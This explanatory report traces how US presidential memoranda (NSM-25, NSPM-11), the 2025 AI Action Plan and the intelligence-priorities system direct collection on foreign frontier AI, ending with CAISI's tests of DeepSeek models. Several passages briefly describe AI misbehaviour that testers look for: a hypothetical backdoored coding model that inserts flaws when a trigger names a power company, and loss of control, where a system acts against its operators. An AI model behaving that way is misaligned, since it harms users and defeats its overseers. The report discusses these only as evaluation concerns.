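# US government mandates to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI development

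## How US agencies are told what to collect

Presidents and Congress use orders, recommendations and laws to direct federal agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models in other countries and the projects that build them. China is the main subject. President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024. The White House later published an action plan, and in June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11. Congress has added requirements by statute.

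All of these feed into an older system that officials use to decide what the US intelligence community works on. The community consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads it, and the DNI's office (ODNI) helps coordinate it.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size, in chips and weeks, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. If an official in Washington wants to know how large a Chinese developer's next training run will be, several groups of people have to act before anyone looks for the answer.

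### From the president to a finished report

The President's Intelligence Priorities is the top-level list of what US agencies should collect. President Biden set out the procedure for it in a July 2022 White House memorandum, *The President's Intelligence Priorities* (NSM-12). The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, must meet at least every two years to update the list and recommend it to the president. If the deputies cannot agree, the matter goes to their superiors, and then to the president if they cannot agree either. The list is secret, but it is unlikely to name a single company's training run. The entry that covers one might be as broad as "China's advanced technology".

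ODNI turns that list into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF), a secret ranking of subjects that guides what agencies collect and analyse. ODNI's January 2021 directive, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, sets out the rules. A senior government expert on each topic weighs competing requests from agencies and policymakers and recommends a rank to the DNI. The president and the national security advisor set the top tier. Only the DNI can change a rank, whether on their instruction, after a routine review, or in response to something new. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the NIPF "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence, since officials use it to allocate resources as well as to steer collection.

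NSM-12 also lets the DNI, after consulting the national security advisor, raise any item in the framework to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time. If a Chinese laboratory released a model that US officials had not expected, the DNI could move Chinese AI to the top within days, without waiting for the deputies.

The training run first appears by name in a collection requirement, a formal statement of something agencies are to find out. Every requirement carries a code that ties it to a topic in the NIPF, and a question filed under a low-ranking topic is less likely to get a satellite pass or a week of a translator's time. The DNI approves requirements and settles conflicts between them, and a National Intelligence Collection Board advises on which collectors to assign to what.

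Agencies then have to collect the information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, might read messages between the developer and its chip supplier. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources, might find an engineer willing to talk. Satellite photographs of a data centre would show its cooling plant and electrical substation, from which an expert can estimate how many chips the site could run. These methods may all fail. A high rank in the NIPF gives an agency a reason to look and a claim on funding, but it does not supply sources. John Sipher, who spent nearly three decades at the CIA working mostly on Russia, recalled in Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that he and his colleagues had not trained to hunt terrorists and had to learn when the September 2001 attacks made it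 the agency's top priority. Finding out about training runs requires people who know what one looks like from outside, and few people do.

Finally, an analyst combines the fragments to make a rough estimate of the training run's size from its power use, number of chips and duration. The resulting report goes into the Library of National Intelligence, a central repository. ODNI uses the library to check whether agencies are answering the questions set out in the priorities, and the DNI reports on this to the president once a year. A topic on which the library holds little may get more effort in the next round.

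Most such reports stay secret, but a few are public, including ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which has a short section on AI.

### Which document governs the priorities now

NSM-12 is probably still in force, since there is no evidence that it has been replaced. Presidential directives outlast the president who signs them unless a later directive replaces them, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. NSM-25 cites NSM-12, which shows that Biden's staff still treated it as the governing text in October 2024. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in June 2026 but did not mention NSM-12, which is older and covers every subject of intelligence, so it is unlikely to count as guidance associated with an AI memorandum. Trump also reorganised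 the National Security Council on his first day back in office, through the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). That does not affect NSM-12 either, because Biden had provided for the Deputies Committee to work under whatever directive came next.

A secret directive may have replaced NSM-12. In October 2025, EPIC listed eight national security memoranda from Trump's second term. Seven were public, and none of those dealt with intelligence priorities. The successor to NSM-12 could be the eighth, NSPM-6, which was secret, or NSPM-9 or NSPM-10, which the list doesn't cover, though nothing points to one in particular.

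ODNI's directive on the NIPF cites as its authority NSPD-26, a Bush-era order that Biden revoked in NSM-12. The directive's January 2021 text is the latest version listed in the Federation of American Scientists' index of intelligence directives. The outdated citation seems to matter little, because Biden told ODNI in NSM-12 to keep running the framework.

NSM-12 sets a procedure for choosing intelligence priorities. The list of priorities itself should have come up for revision by the summer of 2024 and again by the summer of 2026. If officials kept to that timetable, the Trump administration has used Biden's procedure to set its current priorities.

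### Who spies, who coordinates and who only tests

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) after the September 2001 attacks, on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, believed that the attacks would have been prevented if agencies had talked to one another (House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, 2026). The DNI's office does not itself run agents or intercept calls. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in the summer of 2026, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the office should work like a corporate board, setting priorities and resolving disputes, according to MeriTalk.

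The DNI oversees the intelligence agencies but has only partial control of their budgets, and several of the largest collectors, including the NSA, sit inside the Pentagon, as The Washington Times (2026) pointed out. The NIPF directive reflects these limits by letting the DNI direct what agencies collect except when the defence secretary exercises tasking authority under plans that the two have agreed.

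ODNI has also been shrinking, and *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the cuts reached its coordination staff in June 2026. About 20 people then left the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. They included the senior officers who oversaw analysis of China, Russia and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reported that by late October Clayton was making sweeping changes to undo the work of the previous two directors. This upheaval makes an order to the DNI somewhat less effective, because the DNI's office would have to pass a new AI priority down to the collectors.

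In October 2026, Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio, which covers domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The official who approves collection on foreign AI is now also one of the main users of the results. This may speed up requests for intelligence on AI, but it also strengthens an old concern that a director close to the president will pressure analysts to reach convenient conclusions.

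The Energy Department is a less obvious member of the intelligence community. Its intelligence office grew out of nuclear work and can draw on the department's national laboratories, which operate three of the world's fastest supercomputers. People who build and power such machines can help assess foreign training runs by judging what a cluster can do and whether a reported figure is plausible.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is not part of the intelligence community. It belongs to the Commerce Department's standards institute and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing charter *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the tasks that the commerce secretary gave it. CAISI is to be industry's main contact in government for AI testing, run unclassified evaluations of models' capabilities and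 dangers, and lead the evaluation of both American and adversary systems. It also makes voluntary agreements with companies, develops testing methods with other agencies and helps write standards. None of these tasks authorizes CAISI to spy. Its staff can test a Chinese model that has been published or is on sale, but they cannot examine one that its developer keeps private. They would also need an intelligence agency to tell them how many chips the developer's next model will require.

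### Four kinds of instruction

A presidential memorandum is an order, usually worded with "shall", and has the same legal effect as an executive order. The officials it names have to carry it out, but only the president can make them do so. Trump's NSPM-11 ends with the customary clauses, which make it subject to existing law and available money and give no outsider a right to enforce it in court. A successor can cancel a memorandum with a signature, which is how NSM-25 ended after less than twenty months.

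The White House can also recommend that agencies collect intelligence without ordering them to. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the intelligence agencies, along with CAISI and others, collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Agency heads work for the president and have good reason to follow such recommendations, but an agency that does nothing has not disobeyed an order. Being named in the plan also does not give an agency legal authority to collect if it lacks that authority.

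Statutes are the most binding form of instruction, because the president cannot rescind them and Congress can attach a deadline, a recipient and a budget. President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law soon afterwards, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. From then on, no president could abolish it alone. On intelligence, though, Congress often requires a report and leaves the agencies to work out what they need to collect. For example, section 617 of the intelligence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Annual Threat Assessment. A duty to report on a subject indirectly pressures agencies to collect on it, since an analyst with nothing to write will ask for collection.

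The fourth kind, a task-force charter, sets up a group, names its members and gives them a job. The members have only the powers they already held, unless the charter rests on a statute or directive that confers new ones. A task force under the DNI can therefore get a good deal collected, because its chair can already direct collection. A task force with the same charter but a chair from the Commerce Department would have to request collection.

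### What a classified annex hides

Biden attached a secret annex to NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The public text reveals only that the annex dealt with further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised another annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026.

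An outsider cannot tell from such a sentence which agencies have orders under the annex, what subjects the orders cover or when the answers are due. The annex might contain a detailed list of questions about Chinese laboratories, or it might say nothing about them. This makes the public evidence lopsided. If a subject appears in the published text, the government has certainly asked for it. If a subject is missing, the government may have asked for it in secret. The NIPF adds a second layer of the same problem, because a topic can rise or fall there without any new memorandum at all. (Four foreign governments are better placed than the American public: ODNI prepares a releasable version of the priorities for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.)

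Official summaries are an imperfect substitute for the directives themselves. The Bush administration's 2008 cybersecurity directive, NSPD-54, stayed secret until EPIC obtained it in 2014, after nearly five years of requests and litigation. Its text differed significantly from the description the government had published.

### Five things an agency might look for

"Intelligence on foreign AI" can mean at least five different things, and a mandate for one of them need not extend to the others.

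1. Capabilities: what a foreign model can do. Can a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model find and exploit software flaws without human help?
2. Inputs: the chips, electricity, data, money and people that go into making a model. How many advanced chips does a certain data centre hold, and who sold them?
3. Hostile use of AI against the United States. Is a foreign military using a language model to plan intrusions into American power companies?
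4. Operations against US developers. Has a foreign service placed someone inside an American laboratory to copy a model's files? Work on this is counterintelligence, meaning the effort to find and stop foreign spying, theft and sabotage. Biden's staff listed the usual methods in NSM-25, from research partnerships and investment schemes to insiders and hacking.
5. Catastrophic-risk posture: what a foreign government or developer believes and does about AI causing mass harm. Does a Chinese developer test its models for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop? Would it halt a training run if a test went badly?

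The first two are about how strong a rival is, and the next two are about what it is doing to the United States. Posture is different in kind, because even a developer with no hostile intent could be careless and cause an accident that might affect other countries.

A fact can belong under two of these headings because it can answer more than one of the questions they cover. The size of the next training run, measured in chips and weeks, is an input, but it is also evidence of capability because larger runs tend to produce stronger models. If a Chinese company has stolen an American model's files, the theft is an operation against a US developer, and it also changes the estimate of what the Chinese company's own models will be able to do.

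The most important overlap here is between capability and posture. Suppose a source hands over a Chinese laboratory's internal test report, which shows that its newest model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. An analyst working on capabilities will record what the model can do and may stop there. An analyst working on posture would want to know why the laboratory ran the test, who saw the result and whether the release went ahead anyway. The government may hold the report without having assigned anyone to ask those posture questions. Because each topic in the NIPF has its own rank, code and expert, the heading under which officials file a question also affects how hard anyone looks for the answer.

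## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum

In the published text of NSM-25, Biden told officials to review intelligence priorities so that agencies would get better at spotting foreign spying on the American AI industry. That is narrower than the memorandum's reputation as the order that set American spies to tracking rival countries' AI. Almost everything else in it is about staying ahead in AI, managing its risks or using it inside the US government. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Zach Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies, only one of which deals with intelligence priorities.

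Biden had called for the memorandum in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives the example of NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a huge arms build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. The memorandum contains much less about US rivals than NSC-68 did, and does not name China, the obvious one.

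### The order on intelligence priorities

Section 3.2(b)(i) of the published text required the staff of the National Security Council and ODNI to review the President's Intelligence Priorities and the NIPF within 90 days. They then had to recommend changes that would "improve identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats" to the US AI ecosystem and closely related industries, such as chip design and production.

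This order is a counterintelligence mandate that directs agencies to identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. It appears in a section on protecting US AI from such threats, just below a paragraph on how foreign states try to acquire American research. If a Chinese company trains a model on its own chips and data and has no contact with an American laboratory, the order gives analysts no reason to study the model, however capable it is. The order would apply if the company paid an engineer in California for a copy of an American model's weights (the trained parameters that make the model work).

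In practice, protecting American technology also produces some knowledge of foreign programmes. An officer protecting American chip designers will want to know which designs Chinese firms are struggling with, because thieves are easier to catch if you know what they need. But this knowledge will be patchy, because it covers what a foreign developer wants from Americans and not what the developer can already do alone.

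White House staff described the order more strongly than Biden had written it. Biden asked for recommendations about priorities, but the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) announced that gathering intelligence on "our competitors' operations against our AI sector" was now a top-tier priority. The subject is the same as in the order, since counterintelligence deals with operations against American companies. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also described the priority as already set when he launched the memorandum at the National War College. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said that top-tier status would mean "more resources and more personnel" for countering theft and espionage. Perhaps Biden had already made the decision, or made it in the memorandum's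 secret annex, and the review was meant to work out the details.

The White House fact sheet also contains a much broader sentence, which is probably one source of the memorandum's reputation. It states that NSM-25 includes steps to "track and counter adversary development and use of AI" where national security is at stake. Tracking development would mean following what Chinese laboratories build, whether or not they steal anything. No public clause of the memorandum orders that. The closest is a remark in the introduction that US institutions built systems to track adversaries' use of new technology during past technological transitions.

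So the fact sheet either summarises the memorandum loosely or describes secret orders in the annex. It seems likely that at least part of it draws on the annex, because it also mentions an order to give AI developers timely counterintelligence information, while the public text has only a general policy of giving companies "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary.

Outside readers mostly took the public order as a defence against spies. CSIS discussed it under the heading "Counterintelligence" and argued that it makes little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China can steal them cheaply. It added that attackers need not be governments, citing a criminal group that in 2022 took source code and graphics-card designs from the chipmaker Nvidia, along with the login details of more than 71,000 employees. Bloomberg Government read the order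 the same way in its launch-day headline, *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024).

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum line by line in *Noteworthy* (2024). Commenting on the order on priorities, Sam Howell wrote about Chinese espionage in the chip industry, which she thought had intensified since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Bill Drexel added that frontier models are a special problem because they take so much time, energy and money to build and are so easy to transport and steal. Neither treated the passage as an instruction to study Chinese models.

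The order's narrowness is odd given how much officials worried about surprise. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), the evening before the release, a senior official warned that slow adoption of AI could expose the country to "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". Sullivan repeated the warning the next day. The usual protection against surprise is to learn more about the rival, but Biden's public remedy was for American agencies to adopt AI faster and for American companies to keep their lead.

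### Neighbouring orders that touch on foreign AI

Several other orders come close to asking about foreign AI, and each stops short in its own way.

Section 3.2(b)(ii), on the AI supply chain, is the closest to the intelligence agencies' usual work. ODNI, working with the Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, had 180 days to identify the chain's critical nodes and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks. A node could be a chip factory in Taiwan, so analysts would have to look well beyond the United States, but they would be looking for sabotage or a blockade rather than tracking the progress of China's own laboratories. Michael Depp of CNAS thought the supply chain got too little attention because much of it runs through allied countries and people tend to take it for granted.

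Shaw saw a more aggressive use for this work. He suggested that knowing where the chokepoints are would help the United States and its allies make better use of their own hold over the supply chain, as they already do with export controls. He could well be right, and this use would push agencies to find out which parts Chinese developers cannot make themselves. But it goes beyond Biden's request, which covered only threats from foreign actors.

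In section 3.1(c)(iii), Biden gave the director of the National Economic Council, who coordinates economic policy in the White House, 180 days to organise an assessment of the American AI industry's relative competitive advantage. It could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and its electricity needs, and the companies big enough to build frontier models. These are mostly inputs to AI development. The word "relative" implies a comparison, but Biden gave no intelligence agency a part in the assessment, and its questions are about where the American advantage comes from and what might endanger it. Lael Brainard (2024) answered some of them on the day of the launch in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, where she credited the American lead to an innovative private sector, talent, chip design and the way American markets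 allocate capital, among other things.

Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, welcomed the assessment but thought it pointed to a larger gap. He wrote that the United States often learns too late that it is behind in a technology, citing 5G and advanced chipmaking. He wanted a permanent capability for "net assessment", which would combine what the intelligence agencies know about technology abroad with analysis of trends at home. This was the most pointed criticism any early commentator made of the memorandum's treatment of foreign AI. It concerned which country was ahead and did not address how carefully foreign developers were working.

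Only one of the memorandum's orders, a minor one, explicitly requires a study of conditions in other countries. In section 3.1(c)(ii), Biden told the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers to analyse the market for AI talent "in the United States and overseas", as far as reliable data allowed. Economists would do this work using published statistics.

Section 5 is the most relevant to catastrophic-risk posture. It gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including guidance on how to engage with competitors. To write such guidance, diplomats would need some idea of what Chinese officials think about AI accidents and which limits they might accept. Biden named the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the US mission to the United Nations and the Agency for International Development (USAID)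 to help, but not ODNI. The State Department has its own intelligence bureau and could have asked other intelligence agencies for help, but no agency had to collect intelligence for the strategy.

Biden's team was already asking China such questions directly. Sullivan recalled that Biden and President Xi had agreed in San Francisco in late 2023 to a dialogue on AI risk and safety, and that American experts had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. He defended such talks as a way to understand risks better and correct misperceptions. They provide information on the other side's posture, but only what it chooses to share.

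Finally, section 6 required seven bodies, including ODNI, to give the president a detailed yearly account of what they had done under every part of the memorandum, beginning after 270 days and continuing for at least five more years. The CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies had to write their own accounts, which ODNI would attach in full. Had the reporting continued, the White House would have had a good record of whether agencies carried out the orders. Biden did not require anyone to publish the reports.

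### A broad definition of safety, applied at home

NSM-25 defines AI safety unusually broadly. Section 7 defines it as the mechanisms by which people and organisations reduce the harm that can come from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". The definition also covers the systems built around the models and the ways people use them. It does not depend on hostile intent or nationality, so a Chinese laboratory that loses control of a model has a safety failure just as an American one does.

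The memorandum's introduction also mentions such accidents, stating that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. Paul Scharre of CNAS singled out this line as significant because much of the memorandum is about the danger of falling behind.

Section 3.3 gave the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute had to check whether the models could help with hacking operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities. The last two are close to what researchers mean by loss of control. The section also required the NSA to build a capacity for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department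 to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

In the memorandum's public text, Biden did not ask for intelligence on AI safety abroad, such as whether Chinese developers test their models for autonomous malicious behaviour, what they do when a model fails a test, or whether the Chinese government has a plan for an AI accident. The omission is clearest in ODNI's assignments. Biden told ODNI and seven other agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness (section 3.3(h)), and he told ODNI to help rethink the country's intelligence priorities on AI (section 3.2). No public order connected ODNI's work on safety with its work on foreign threats.

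The memorandum left some room to test foreign models, though. Its definition of a frontier model has no nationality requirement. It called for the Energy Department's test facilities to be able to take in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and did not limit these to American ones. The text therefore allowed officials to run the nuclear tests on a Chinese open-weight model. But Biden didn't order this, and the Safety Institute's tests relied on cooperation from developers, which in practice meant American companies. Testing a foreign model would also reveal mainly what it can do. A tester with only the finished model can learn little about its developer's safety practices, which are mostly a matter of what people inside the company decided and why.

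The memorandum's critics did not discuss this gap. The Atlantic Council, also a Washington think tank, had ten experts mark up the text for DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They worried about vague definitions, weak training and accountability, narrowly drafted prohibitions and officials relying too much on AI. All the concerns in the published summary are about American agencies' own use of AI. This is partly because the experts chosen cared most about user rights. Still, few people in Washington seem to have asked at the time whether US intelligence should look at foreign safety practice.

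### What the annex might have covered

Any order missing from the public text could be in the classified annex, which, according to its public description, covers sensitive issues "including countering adversary use of AI". On a White House call the day before the launch, a senior official told reporters that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Section 6 required agencies to report on their assignments in the annex as well as those in the public text, so the annex contained orders to at least some of those agencies.

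An order to watch how foreign militaries use AI would fit these descriptions well. An order to track the capabilities of Chinese models would also fit, since a capable model in an adversary's hands is a threat. An order to track foreign laboratories' safety posture would fit less well, because a careless laboratory that causes an accident isn't an adversary using AI against anyone. The words "including" and "primarily" leave room for such an order, but the official descriptions give no positive reason to think there was one.

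### Deadlines on both sides of a change of president

Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office. His successor, who had promised to scrap the executive order that had called for it, therefore inherited nearly all the relevant deadlines. Chilukuri wrote in his CNAS comments that anything due after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration took it up.

| Order | Who had to act | Due | Public result |
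|---|---|---|---|
| Review of intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 | None known |
| Strategy on AI norms, with guidance on competitors | State Department | 21 February 2025 | None known |
| Analysis of AI talent at home and overseas | Council of Economic Advisers | 22 April 2025 | Report of 14 January 2025 |
| Assessment of US competitive advantage | National Economic Council director | 22 April 2025 | None known |
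| Critical nodes in the supply chain | ODNI | 22 April 2025 | None known |
| First yearly reports | Seven departments and offices | 21 July 2025 | None known |

The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after Trump's inauguration. Shaw expected Biden's White House to finish it before leaving and thought the recommendations would help shape the new administration's priorities. No official has publicly confirmed this forecast, but that is little evidence against it, because the priorities are secret and the recommendations almost certainly were too.

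Indirect evidence supports Shaw, because Biden's officials were rushing out related work in their last week. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), by the Council of Economic Advisers, appeared on 14 January, more than three months before the talent analysis was due. It fits the order closely and links to Brainard's statement on the memorandum. ODNI's *ICD 505*, a directive on how the intelligence community governs its own AI, followed three days later. It cites NSM-25 and describes itself as advancing the memorandum's goals. Agencies had also essentially completed the tasks in Biden's earlier executive order by the time Trump repealed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. The review needed only White House staff and ODNI, which made it one of the easier jobs to finish early, so they probably finished it.

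It is more doubtful whether agencies met the later deadlines. NSM-25 remained in force, but as Shaw noted, a president can informally tell agencies to stop carrying out a memorandum long before he rescinds it. Another late Biden order, which Trump had left in place, required the Defense and Energy departments to list federal sites for AI data centres by 28 February 2025. By early April neither had publicly listed any, according to *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), a review by the law firm WilmerHale. If agencies missed a public deadline on a policy the new president liked, they may well have missed secret ones too.

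### Sixteen months in limbo

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He did not revoke NSM-25, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend by 6 March 2025 which to rescind. On 23 January, Trump issued his own AI order. The Council on Foreign Relations expected that order to force a review of NSM-25 as well, and thought Trump might keep most of the memorandum because Biden had designed it to promote American leadership.

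On 2 April WilmerHale reported that Trump had still not rescinded the memorandum, and it remained in effect for another fourteen months. Shaw had predicted that Trump would keep or extend the parts on foreign threats, perhaps naming China openly, but he also said it might be more convenient to repeal the whole memorandum and replace the parts worth keeping.

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with NSPM-11. The new memorandum does this in a single sentence and gives no reason for dropping any particular order. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The rescission removed NSM-25's broad definition of AI safety, and NSPM-11's list of definitions has no entry for the term. It also ended the yearly reports. The second round would have been due in July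 2026, so the president received one set at most.

Any change officials made to the intelligence priorities in January 2025 may have outlasted the memorandum, because those priorities are based on NSM-12 and ODNI's framework, which Trump left in place. If foreign spying on American AI companies did reach the top tier, it will remain there until officials change its ranking.

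## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the government's tests of Chinese models

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 goes further than the public text of NSM-25, because it recommends collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects whether or not the developer has stolen anything from an American company. The plan puts no agency in charge of this, and no known public document shows what the intelligence agencies did about it. The plan also recommends that CAISI test Chinese models. That work is much easier to follow, since CAISI published at least six assessments over the next fourteen months.

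### Foreign AI in the plan's text

The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. Each contains short explanations followed by lists of recommended actions. Justin Curl indexed the actions by agency and counted roughly 125 to 150, depending on how one treats joint actions. In the text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), five of them would have agencies gather information about foreign AI.

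| Recommended action | Place in the plan | Agencies named |
|---|---|---|
| "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" | Innovation pillar, "Enable AI Adoption" | Intelligence community, Energy Department, CAISI, National Security Council, White House science office |
| Update joint assessments of the "comparative level of adoption of AI tools" | Innovation pillar, "Enable AI Adoption" | Defense Department leads, with ODNI |
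| Assess "security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI | Diplomacy and security pillar, passage on national security risks in frontier models | CAISI leads, with national security agencies |
| Study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" | Innovation pillar, passage on free speech and American values | Commerce Department, through CAISI |
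| "collaborate with IC officials on global chip export control enforcement" | Diplomacy and security pillar, passage on export controls | Commerce Department leads |

The intelligence item appears, unexpectedly, in "Enable AI Adoption", which opens with a complaint that large American organisations, especially in healthcare, are slow to take up AI. Two of the section's four recommendations are about fixing that. The item may be there simply to keep two jobs for the intelligence agencies together, because it comes just after the assessments of foreign adoption.

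The recommendation's three verbs roughly follow the path from the president's priorities to a finished report. CAISI and the White House science office don't collect intelligence themselves, so they are included mainly to read the reports and advise on which facts about a training run are worth having. The White House named a leader for many of its other recommendations, but for this one it asked only for "collaboration" between five bodies, which would make it hard to say who was at fault if nothing happened.

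The adoption assessments compare how widely the "national security establishments" of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries use AI tools. This is useful to know because an army that uses mediocre models in every headquarters might gain more from AI than one with a brilliant model in a pilot project. The word "update" implies that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had already made such assessments. The plan calls them "AI net assessments", the term Chilukuri had used when he said NSM-25 lacked a permanent way to compare countries. They are less than he wanted, because they cover the use of AI but not who is ahead in building it.

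The third recommendation concerns foreign models that Americans use, including "the possibility of backdoors", meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. For example, a Chinese coding model might write sound code for years, then insert a flaw when a prompt names a certain power company. The evaluations are also supposed to cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

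The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already assigned most of this work to CAISI in June 2025. The plan added the White House's backing and an instruction to publish, "as appropriate", what CAISI found about the politics of Chinese models.

The recommendation on chips would produce information about inputs. Commerce and intelligence officials would watch for countries through which smugglers divert advanced American chips, and anyone who can count diverted chips has part of an estimate of how much computing power Chinese laboratories have. In a separate item, the drafters asked agencies to help American developers guard against hackers and insiders, which carries on NSM-25's counterintelligence work. (They listed CAISI there alongside "other appropriate members of the IC", apparently forgetting that it isn't one.)

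### What "may have national security implications" lets in

The White House limited the intelligence item to projects that "may have national security implications". This excludes very little, because an analyst need only argue that a project could have such implications, without showing that it threatens anyone. The AI Action Plan doesn't define national security, but elsewhere it names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as areas where powerful AI could bring new risks. Almost any frontier model is now capable enough in software and biology to qualify.

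The other words are also broad. A "project" includes the chips, staff, unreleased models and release decisions as well as the finished product. "Foreign" covers laboratories in Paris as well as Beijing, whereas the plan uses "adversaries" to refer only to hostile states. "Frontier" must mean something like the best a country has, because the plan also refers to frontier models from China, and Chinese models have mostly trailed American ones.

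This wording is broad enough to cover how a developer handles catastrophic risks. If a Chinese company trained a model that could help someone design a pathogen, tested it poorly and posted it online for anyone to download, the release would have national security implications for the United States, even if nobody at the company meant Americans any harm. An intelligence officer who wanted to ask how the company had tested the model could cite the Action Plan. The public order in NSM-25 would not have supported that question, because the company had not spied on anyone.

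But the White House didn't ask for this. An agency could do everything the item recommends by reporting only on chip counts and benchmark scores. The plan's stated concern is winning a race, and an analyst short of time will probably start with the questions senior officials ask most often.

### How the intelligence agencies responded

The plan recommends actions rather than ordering them. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". The plan's objective is to "articulate policy recommendations", according to its introduction, as reproduced on Ernest Chiang's website. The intelligence item has no deadline and requires no report. NSM-25's review of intelligence priorities was narrower, but it had an assigned owner and a deadline.

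Still, one of the three officials who signed the introduction was Marco Rubio, the national security adviser at the time. He could have had foreign AI given a higher priority in the NIPF without the Action Plan, though any such change would be secret.

The closest thing to public evidence of collection comes from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They received classified briefings and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, and their November 2026 report has a classified annex, so the agencies had some classified information about Chinese AI. But this is weak evidence about the Action Plan's effects, because the agencies might have collected the same information without it. The briefings also might have been mainly about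 hacking or about companies' ties to the Chinese military, which the report covers in a public annex.

To address one practical obstacle, the shortage of people who understand training runs, the AI Action Plan recommended recruiting leading AI researchers into the intelligence agencies, as well as CAISI and the Energy and Defense departments.

### CAISI's first tests: DeepSeek and Kimi K2

On 30 September 2025, within ten weeks of the plan, CAISI published an evaluation of three models by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had become popular around the world that January. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other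 agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model could match V3.1's performance at a cost 35 per cent lower on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

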